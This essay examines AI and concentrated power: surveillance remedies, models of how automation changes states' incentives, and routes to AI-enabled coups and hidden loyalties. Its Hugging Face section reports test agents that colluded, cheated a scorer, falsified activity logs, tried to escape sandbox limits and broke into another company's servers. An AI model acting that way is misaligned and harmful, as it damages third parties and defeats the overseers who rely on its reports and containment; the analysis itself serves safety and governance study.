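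Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology exists, as a reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out in a comment. Bostrom offers no overall verdict. He says the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and warns that they could protect despots from rebellion. He adds that political progress might end for good if a pernicious ideology captured a world government.

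The policing half of Bostrom's remedy is also poorly suited to misaligned AI. The Panopticon is meant to catch people who plan mass murder, but the developers of a misaligned system may have no harmful intentions. Surveillance could still help to enforce a ban on building such systems. But the Panopticon depends on AI to interpret what everyone does, and if that AI were misaligned, it would already be part of the system used to control people. Bostrom also concedes that stronger control at home may make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. He wants governments to have only enough power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, but libertarians doubt that a government with that power would use it only against those acts.

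### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that the company did not intend to release.

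OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened, two from METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

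The agents were trying to pass the test, in which each task was to exploit a specified weakness in software and retrieve a hidden code. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Within hours the agents had found a way to get the codes by cheating. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

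According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Their written reasoning shows that many knew they were going beyond their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Others refused to take part, but at the attack's height, over 90% of the agents on the message board quickly joined in.

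The incident supports the first step of the misalignment argument. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication also increased, probably because the company had taught its agents to work together on other tasks. The incident also gives some support to instrumental convergence, since some agents set aside their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

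The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. In May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files it could not open. The agent tried and failed to break through the restrictions on its internet access.

None of this shows that the agents wanted to take over or could have. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". When Hugging Face cut off their access, some agents assumed the service was down and waited for it to return. Agents did falsify parts of their activity records in at least 7% of the transcripts, but these falsifications were small trials of ways to fool the scorer. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

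Cotra (2026), one of his fellow investigators, was more alarmed. Speaking for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that future agents could secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the firm. She also admits that the July agents were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky". Her comparison captures how quickly agents have progressed in scale and teamwork, but agents that cooperate for a few days to pass a test still lack the lasting aim of holding power that her scenario requires.

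The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the most important questions: how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants a full inquiry to cover both. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

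### Whether OpenAI was to blame

An obvious objection is that OpenAI was careless, which would make the breach an institutional failure rather than a technological one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also points to gaps in monitoring and governance.

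OpenAI's own account supports them. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. After an alert on 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it applies to its public products, and it later found that its standard ChatGPT set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. It had not applied its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning either, which it says would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. But that claim concerns the version of the system in use in August, after OpenAI had studied the attack, which makes it less impressive.

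These mistakes explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why the agents attacked another company. If a laboratory lets a virus escape, its managers are at fault, but the virus is still dangerous. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Either better containment or better-aligned agents could have prevented the attack.

Better containment would help a lot with present systems, but it may not be enough for more capable ones. In early July OpenAI took the compromised service offline and blocked the routes it knew about, then restarted its tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet through a previously unknown weakness. Even a hundredfold reduction in attacking behaviour would leave about seven of the 700 attackers, if it applied to all of them equally, and hundreds of agents joined this attack after one of them shared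 a discovery. An institution that relies on containment therefore has to contain agents almost every time, even as they get better at finding its mistakes.

Even if OpenAI's carelessness fully explained the attack, that would not show that states are the greater danger. OpenAI is a private company, and no government ordered the attack. Rivalry between states may have contributed to the industry's haste, but a government laboratory that ran the same tests with the same safeguards switched off could have had the same result, and might have found it easier to keep secret. In this case, Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring alerted the company to suspicious activity.

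## How advanced AI could change the way states treat their people

Some people think the danger comes from how AI could change governments' incentives. Governments treat their people decently partly because they need them, and AI could end that need even if every system follows its instructions and every official starts with good intentions.

### What rulers have needed from people

Modern governments have raised most of their money by taxing what people earn. They have also needed soldiers and police to defend the state, officials to run it and workers to keep the economy going. Because governments depended on them, people had something to withhold. Taxpayers could hide their income, soldiers could refuse to fire, officials could delay an order or tell a journalist about it, and workers could strike.

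Rulers who depended on their people as workers and soldiers often found it easier to bargain with them than to fight them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence did much to make states more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Factories strengthened workers' bargaining position. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research by Van Noort, who argued that manufacturing jobs make democracy more likely because they make mass protest easier to start and harder to suppress.

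People do not gain rights just because others need their labour. Slave owners depended on the work of slaves, whom they could force to work, and gave them no rights. South Africa's white minority relied on Black workers for decades without letting them vote. That began to change when the workers could organise. The government legalised African trade unions after the Soweto uprising of 1976, and in 1985 about 240,000 workers took part in 390 strikes. The strikes cut into profits while investors were moving their money abroad, and prominent white businessmen began to meet the banned African National Congress, which won the election of 1994. If machines had run the mines and factories, the strikes would have cost the owners very little.

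AI could eventually meet all of these needs by doing the work that governments tax, flying the drones, watching the streets and processing the permits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. Present systems are far from replacing a whole population. Even a government that needed only a tenth of its workers would have to bargain with that tenth, though it might feel free to ignore everyone else.

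### Repress, concede or share power

*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2005), sets out the best-known model of this bargaining. The model divides society into a ruling elite and a much larger group of citizens who can sometimes threaten a revolution. The elite can repress the citizens, placate them with concessions such as taxing the rich to help the poor, or give them the vote, and it chooses whichever option leaves it best off.

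Suppose repression would cost the rulers 30 and concessions would cost 20, so they concede. The 30 consists of 12 for police and soldiers and 18 in output lost to strikes. AI that watches crowds might reduce the first cost to 6, and AI that does the strikers' jobs might reduce the second to 4. Repression would then cost 10, so the rulers would repress even though their motives hadn't changed. Most of the saving in this example comes from replacing the strikers, so repression could become cheaper even in a country without surveillance cameras.

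These numbers are invented. The best evidence on how AI has affected the cost of repression comes from China. AI could also make concessions cheaper. If it made the country so rich that the rulers could satisfy everyone for 5, they would keep making concessions. The argument therefore holds only if repression becomes cheaper than concessions, not just cheaper than it used to be.

The full model also accounts for rulers breaking their promises. A crowd can fill the capital for a month but not for twenty years, so rulers who promise higher pensions have little reason to pay them once the crowd has gone home. After the Soweto uprising, the South African government announced that it would stop creating "homelands", the nominally independent territories to which it assigned Black citizens. It created two more after the unrest died down.

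If people expect rulers to break their promises, concessions will not prevent a revolution. Democracy can, because it gives future decisions to the people who want the promises kept. Robinson and Acemoglu conclude that elites may have to create democracy when repression is costly enough and nobody believes their promises. Suppose democracy would cost the rulers 25, and a revolution far more:

| Cost of repression | If people trust the rulers' promises | If they do not |
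|---|---|---|
| 30 | Concessions (20) | Democracy (25) |
| 22 | Concessions (20) | Repression (22) |
| 10 | Repression (10) | Repression (10) |

In the middle row, AI has made repression only slightly easier. Rulers whose promises people trust still make concessions, but rulers whom nobody trusts now choose repression where they would have granted democracy. So distrust, which used to help people win the vote, would now mean that a fairly small improvement in policing is enough to deny it to them.

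Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Democratization or Repression?* that partial concessions can also fail because people may take them as a sign of weakness and demand more, which can force an elite to choose between repression and full democracy.

### When people would revolt

Citizens also have to decide whether a revolution is worth it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu and Robinson that year's economics prize with Simon Johnson, explained this decision using a simple version of their model. This version leaves out repression and covers only when people would revolt.

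Suppose a person can earn 100 by working openly or 60 by hiding the work from the tax collector. An unelected elite seizes everything people earn openly and half of what they hide, so people hide their work and keep 30. A revolution would end the seizures but destroy part of the economy. If half of the economy survived, each person would get 50. People would therefore revolt, and an elite that foresees this gives them the vote instead. If only a fifth survived, each person would get 20 and would rather put up with the elite. In general, people revolt when

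μ > (1 − θ)B/A

where μ is the share of the economy that survives a revolution, θ is the share of hidden income that the elite can seize, and A and B are the incomes from open and hidden work. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.3.

The academy's version assumes that a revolution always succeeds, and that is the first assumption AI would change. If a revolution has only an even chance of success and people end up with nothing when it fails, then one that would preserve half the economy is worth 25 on average, less than the 30 people already have. AI could therefore protect the elite without making revolution hopeless.

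AI could also make a revolt more likely if a government used it to take more from its people but not to protect itself from them. For example, if AI helped the elite find and seize 90% of hidden income, people would keep only 6, and a revolt, a gamble worth 25, would look attractive again.

*Crisis without Collapse*, a formal paper from October 2026, points out that in this kind of model the elite gives people just enough to stop them from revolting. Nobody ever sees a revolution, although the threat of one shapes policy all the time, so a country could lose the protection that threat provides without anyone noticing at the time. The paper treats the vote, constitutional social rights and the welfare state as ways to make concessions last after the threat has passed. It also notes that real elites can misjudge what people will tolerate, in which case revolts would sometimes happen, but it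 leaves modelling this to later work.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from the state to the whole of society. They describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces what they contribute to each. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. David Krueger, a co-author, also has the separate fear that AI systems will have the wrong aims.

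Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. People do it deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They also do it without trying, because a state staffed by people cannot drift too far from what people will accept. The researchers think this unplanned influence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

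The law is one example. Today people write statutes, judges interpret them, and police officers decide whether to fine a driver or let him off. If AI drafted and interpreted the law, it might become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI. Politicians would still pass the bills, but they would depend on AI to tell them what to pass and what it meant.

This could happen without anyone plotting it. A ministry would adopt AI because it was cheaper and quicker than its clerks, and citizens might welcome lower crime and better services. A government that kept people in charge could fall behind rivals that did not. By the time voters wanted to reverse the change, the state might no longer need their cooperation, and might be able to predict and break up their protests.

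The state could tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the government's goodwill. A government that relies on its people's taxes has to keep them productive, and it would lose that incentive if the money came from AI companies instead. They also suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, but expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a country gave up by keeping people involved, the more its companies would gain by evading the rules. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

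Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people's loss of influence could be permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction. This is the weakest part of their case, because a government that does not need its people may neglect them but would not automatically want their land or food. If an AI economy became vastly richer than today's, keeping everyone comfortable might take 1% of its output, and few governments would lose a war because they spent that 1% on their people. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and that any state that reserved these for its people would fall behind its competitors. How bad things would get therefore depends on how intense the competition is, which they do not estimate.

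### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), but they base it on existing rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes on their people's work. Many of these states are poorer and less free than their resource wealth would suggest, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that this happens because a ruler who lives off oil gains little from educating people who live far from the wells.

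They expect AI to have the same effect, because it needs a great deal of capital, few organisations will control it, and it brings in money without needing many workers. They give the example of teachers. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a state that earns nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to pay for one. The resource curse could also be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to prepare their people for other work, and even the richest oil state still needs soldiers and clerks.

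The dictatorships of Oman and Equatorial Guinea complicate the comparison between oil and AI. Both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year from 1995 to 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 in 2010 and most people there remained extremely poor. *Position* (2026), which uses the oil comparison to argue for taxes on AI use, therefore wrongly lists Oman among states where most citizens live in "abject poverty".

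Drago and Laine take the two cases from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers faced a credible threat and built a welfare state to survive it. This fits Robinson and Acemoglu's model well. But if Omanis got clinics because they could threaten the sultan, AI that removes such a threat may also leave rulers with less reason to provide them.

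### How strong the resource curse is

There may be no general resource curse. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, pointed out that most studies compare oil-rich countries with other countries. Saudi Arabia was not a democracy before it found oil, so comparing it with Denmark can lead researchers to blame oil for authoritarianism that predates it. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods to see whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on resources. On the whole, countries did not, and in many tests resources seemed to help democracy.

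Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the pattern shifted in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had mostly gone to foreign companies. They found that after this change, oil did make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies. If they are right, AI's effect on how states treat their people depends heavily on who collects the profits. A government that took most of them would resemble a modern oil state, while one that left them with companies would depend on those companies.

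AI profits may also be harder to capture than oil profits. Oil lies under one country's soil, whereas competition among AI developers can pass most of the benefit to their customers rather than to the developers or the treasury. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, says that where the gains from automation will go is a hard economic question.

Norway is the usual counterexample. About 30% of its state revenue comes from oil, yet it is a rich and stable democracy. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to good government that predated the oil. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts and little corruption. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic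 after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

Norway also weakens a warning sign that Drago and Laine propose. They say people will know the curse is taking hold when states' revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo than that of an average rich country, where taxes on companies brought in 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Norway passed that point without losing its democracy, so the share of revenue from company taxes is of little use as a warning unless one also knows how strong the institutions were.

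Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive when the state gets a large income from oil and gas, which few people work to produce. But the Norwegian state still needs its people. It gets roughly 70% of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians staff its hospitals, police and army. So we can't infer from Norway whether a democracy would survive if the state had no use for anyone's work.

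### A state too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues doubt that AI would strengthen only the government. They draw on a later book in which Acemoglu and Robinson argue that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Acemoglu and Robinson use the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, Leviathan, to describe what lies on either side of the corridor. The "despotic Leviathan" crushes society, and the "absent Leviathan" is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights.

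Cheap monitoring could push a country towards despotism even without new laws. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely, so a government that could detect every offence would gain a great deal of power over its citizens. In 2022, for example, the American road safety agency had Tesla recall its self-driving software because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do the same at empty junctions, and police usually ignore it.

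The same technology could help people escape the state. AI agents could build financial structures too complex for tax inspectors to untangle, or invent convincing false identities. Organisations running thousands of agents might do some of the state's jobs better than the state does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* predicts that, by default, states whose governments adapt slowly will either break up or shrink to a few core functions. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that bad actors will outpace governments that adopt AI too slowly, while governments that adopt it too fast and without safeguards may open the way to AI surveillance.

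A country could have both problems at once. Its police might follow every dissident while its tax office lost track of the richest companies and its hospitals could not keep hackers out. A state's strength depends on whom it is dealing with, and AI could increase its power over some people while reducing its power over others.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI models to score the power of state and society in several countries over time. It placed Britain and the United States inside the corridor, China and Iran on the despotic side, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo near the bottom, with scores of about 3.2 for both state and society. These placements match the book's, but this is weak confirmation because the models were probably trained on the book or discussions of it.

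As part of the oil comparison, Drago and Laine cite the Congo's $24 trillion in untapped minerals and its extreme poverty as an example of the resource curse. But the Congo has been through long wars and its state barely functions in much of its territory, so it may be poor because its government is too weak to help people, whatever its incentives.

### Votes, courts and shares

People could lose their bargaining power as workers and still keep their rights. *How to Count AIs* mentions the counterargument that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, but adds that this must take into account AI's growing importance in the economy.

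Pensioners are good evidence that states can provide for people whose work they do not need. Pensioners cannot strike and will not serve in the army, yet pensions are among the largest items in many democracies' budgets. One reason is that pensioners vote, and another is that workers, who can strike, support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, workers would lose that leverage, and pensioners would have only the votes.

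The value of those votes depends on whether people can make up their own minds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes elections as a way for people to constrain their government, and warns that a government can use AI to constrain them in return. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models how an elite would use AI that makes persuasion cheap. A single elite in power divides the public faster, because a divided public is cheaper to shift later. Competing elites can instead have reason to build agreement, to shut out their rivals. Neither result is reassuring, but the model leaves out the violence and distrust that come with a divided public, which might deter a cautious government.

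AI could also make citizens more politically effective. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that widely available agents could draft policy proposals and run campaigns for groups that cannot afford staff. If only the rich had good agents, inequality would grow. Widely available agents would partly replace the numbers and organisation that factory workers once had. They would not replace the strike, because a government with no elections to lose can ignore even a well-run campaign.

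Courts have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. A judge who rules against a president relies on officials to obey the ruling, and some may risk their careers by doing so. AI doing these officials' work could remove that support if it took instructions only from the president. But engineers could build government systems that will not take actions a court has forbidden, which would make rulings harder to ignore than they are today. Lawmakers would have to insist on this early, and the systems would have to work reliably as their makers intended.

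If every citizen owned shares in the AI companies, people would have an income that does not depend on work, and falling wages would matter less. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds $300,000 per person, which would yield about $9,000 each a year at a 3% return. But the Norwegian state owns that fund, so a future government could change who benefits. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take, though their owners would still rely on courts and police to stop the government from seizing them. Shareholders would also have less leverage than workers, because selling shares only transfers them to someone else and doesn't stop production as a strike does.

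These protections are stronger if people establish them before they need them. In Robinson and Acemoglu's model, citizens demand the vote while they are strong because they expect to be weaker later. If AI will gradually reduce the value of people's work, they have the same reason to strengthen courts, voting rights and ownership now, while governments still depend on their citizens. *Position* applies this reasoning to taxes and urges governments to tax AI before they lose their reasons to care for citizens.

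Nobody knows how long such institutions would last once citizens lost the bargaining power behind them. Democracies have survived recessions, wars and the decline of factory work, and habit, law and public loyalty could preserve them for generations. The model gives less reason for hope, because an elite that no longer fears its citizens has little reason to respect a constitution it could break with few consequences. It might weaken that constitution over decades, or a small group might use AI to seize power suddenly.

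## The danger of a small group taking control, in government or in a company

A president, military commanders or the leaders of an AI company could use AI to stage a coup. People who fear such a coup think that whether it starts in a state or a company matters less than how many people must cooperate for it to succeed. By this standard, a chief executive who needs nobody's help is more dangerous than a president who needs ten thousand soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that in the extreme, one country, one company or even one person could end up with almost all the power in the world.

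### Why coups have needed other people

Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to take part, or by taking part slowly. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the troops hung back, and within hours enough legislators had got inside to vote against martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it credited the vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had obeyed half-heartedly.

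Officials and workers can stop a coup even when soldiers obey its leaders. In March 1920 troops who supported the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin, and the German government fled. Workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and he gave up after four days. Without such help, popularity may not save a government. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that the party of Chilean president Salvador Allende raised its share of the vote from 36% to 44% six months before the army overthrew him in 1973.

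The need for accomplices also makes plots hard to hide. If each member has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, a plot with 20 members has a 12% chance of staying secret, while a plot with two has an 81% chance.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for accomplices by doing the work of soldiers, officials and workers who might otherwise strike. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely had one, because their soldiers were loyal to democratic institutions and expected other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter with an automated army would not have to persuade any soldiers. Automating part of the army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

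The argument is about AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. Forethought acknowledges that the AI of April 2025 was far from this. It identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI workers loyal to a single leader, loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest AI.

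### AI workers loyal to one leader

A head of state is in the best position to get an army of loyal machines. Presidents often formally command their armed forces, so they can demand that military AI obey them without appearing to plan a takeover. Forethought imagines robots trained to follow both the law and the president, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. During a crisis with a rival power, the army might deploy them before anyone had settled that question. A general could make similar demands for the machines under his command. A company chief could replace engineers with AI that follows his every instruction, but he would then control a company rather than an army.

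A president could also use loyal AI without robots. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to replace American federal workers, under this administration or a later one. Forethought is especially worried about bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions, where a human official can refuse to falsify a result.

The most direct protection would be to divide the command of military AI finely enough that no single commander could carry out a coup. If a coup took only a tenth of the army, splitting the army equally among five commanders would give each of them twice the force he needed. Forethought also suggests that large operations should need several officers' approval, that courts might veto unlawful orders, and that people should be able to shut the weapons down remotely. More tentatively, it proposes that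 autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Some of these restraints could slow an army down in a real war, which gives a president a plausible reason to remove them.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve the institution that uses it but secretly works for someone else. An army could buy such a system and notice nothing wrong until its secret controller gave an order.

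Forethought thinks the head of an AI developer is the person most likely to give AI systems a secret loyalty. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign power might also try, but they would usually have less control over how developers make their systems. A chief executive would now need the help of engineers, and any of them might object. If AI did the engineers' work, the executive might not have to tell another person, and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. An army that inspected only the finished product might then be checking for it too late. In 2025 developers could already train AI to deceive its users, but Forethought describes the deception as basic and easy to discover.

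Tests can miss a hidden loyalty just as they can miss a misaligned aim, but somebody had to put the loyalty there, and this may have left traces that auditors can find in the code, the training data or the company's records. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to see all three. It also wants developers to divide the work between separate teams, have several people review the code, and check regularly that nobody has altered a finished model. These precautions must also bind the chief executive, who normally has the authority to waive them.

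A plotter could also be wrong about whom the AI serves. Forethought points out that a misaligned system might help someone stage a coup and later seize power for itself. The plotter would then have caused the catastrophe that people who mainly fear the technology expect.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

A small group that alone had the best AI might not need a loyal army or planted loyalties. It could use the AI to break into military systems, design new weapons or find weaknesses in a constitution. The head of a company might demand unrestricted access in order to work faster, and a president might demand it for national security. Military officers could exploit the same advantage. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers with secret hacking tools break into the AI system that advises the rest of the army. They use it to tell everyone that a coup has broad support and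 has already succeeded, so nobody seriously opposes the coup.

The danger depends on how far ahead the group's AI is. Dwarkesh Patel expects that others can match any advance within twelve months, which is reassuring if AI improves steadily. If AI became twice as effective every four months, a rival twelve months behind would have AI an eighth as effective as the leader's. But Forethought expects progress to accelerate once AI can do AI research. If the doubling took one month, the rival's AI would be less than a four-thousandth as effective. Nobody knows how much military or political power such an advantage would bring.

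Sharing the strongest AI would stop a small group from taking control this way, but it could also give criminals dangerous tools. Forethought would make AI that helps with political strategy widely available, give hacking AI first to the people who protect critical systems, and keep weapons design restricted, with several government bodies supervising it. This goes against the common instinct to let as few people as possible use dangerous AI.

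Forethought also opposes merging AI development into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. It illustrates the danger with a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves, who runs such a project for the US government. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it plant a hidden loyalty in the systems used in the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House. The head of a dominant company could follow almost the same steps.

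*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent loss of control by the public, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought argues that they would fail because AI would replace the people who might otherwise strike or disobey. For that to happen, AI would have to run the power stations, ports and hospitals as well as the army. A coup before then could fail as Kapp's did, because people went on strike or refused to obey.

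### How Amodei ranks the contenders

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that his main fear about autonomous weapons is having too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also ranks the actors that might take control by their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression.

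| Rank | Who might seize or abuse power | Amodei's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | It is autocratic, already runs a high-tech surveillance state, and governs the country second only to the United States in AI |
| 2 | Democracies with leading AI | AI tools need so few operators that leaders could get round the safeguards against using the army and intelligence agencies at home |
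| 3 | Other non-democracies with large data centres | They could seize the data centres and use the AI inside, although they cannot develop the best models themselves |
| 4 | AI companies | They have the models, the expertise and sometimes hundreds of millions of users, but not the legitimacy or infrastructure of a state |

Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to include AI companies on his list. He also has an interest in the list's order. Putting China first supports a ban on selling it advanced chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and helps to justify Anthropic's work for American defence and intelligence agencies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called it "Curious" that companies came fourth and thought Amodei was severely limited in what he could say aloud. Forethought puts companies higher, naming the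 leaders of AI developers, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup.

Amodei's case for ranking companies last is strongest in the near term. A government can arrest its critics with the police it already has, whereas a company would have to do something plainly illegal or at least very suspicious before it could rule anyone. But Amodei also expects powerful AI to be able to break into any computer system and design superior drones. If he is right, companies may soon have the means to use force. They could then be more dangerous than a government that had seized a data centre but could not improve the models in it.

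### The case against company power

Other people think that unelected companies are already the greater danger and that the state keeps them in check. This argument intensified in May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI. *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah attended the encyclical's presentation. According to The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots*, Leo denied that technical power automatically gives anyone the right to govern, and wanted to free technology from "monopolistic control".

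David Sacks praised the pope's concern for human dignity but again raised his fear of a future like Orwell's *1984*. MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Warns Against Big Government Control Over AI* (2026) quotes him asking how people could stop governments from using "sweeping power over AI development" to censor, watch and control citizens. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, replied on X that Sacks "arguably gets the solution exactly backwards". Marcus asked whether America was not already leaving private companies with that same ability, and even punishing those that refused to help with government surveillance.

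The two parts of Marcus's question involve different dangers. If companies can censor and watch people, an elected government is an obvious check on them. But when a government punishes a company for refusing to help with surveillance, the government is the danger, as Sacks fears, and the company was the check on it.

The better argument for Marcus's side is about accountability. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Customers can stop using a product they distrust, but a defendant can't choose which AI the judge consults. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) accepts that individual judges might choose their own AI tools, but its concern is that big technology companies could run one dominant product across the courts. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, add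 that when governments depend on private AI, contracts begin to settle matters that Congress and the civil service used to decide, and the public has no say in them. The public has no say even in terms that protect it. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans, but voters had not chosen Anthropic to set that limit.

A state can inspect, fine or break up a company, but only if it is willing to. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* cites a Bloomberg report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is "the first outside call" for senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides considering moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, spent $5.5 million on Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. Such lobbying is far from a coup, but it shows how companies can influence the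 officials who are supposed to restrain them.

The state could also act too late. Forethought describes a company that automates its own research, builds factories and robots, and makes an army of tiny drones when the government finally tries to break it up. Forethought's other three routes to a coup with military AI are a flawed chain of command, hidden loyalties and hacking, and they all require the state to have deployed such AI already. So even a company chief who wanted to seize power would usually depend on AI the military had bought, and a government could block most of these routes by buying carefully.

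### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It still expects them to help, because some leaders would seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity, and because a leader would need other people's consent to remove some of the safeguards. The hardest case for these safeguards is a government that writes the rules for its own AI.

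One proposed safeguard is law-following AI, which refuses to break the law even when breaking it would serve the people it works for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors based this idea on the law of agency. Agency law assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law, so an employer cannot get around the law by having someone else break it. An AI soldier built on this principle should refuse an illegal order to arrest members of parliament.

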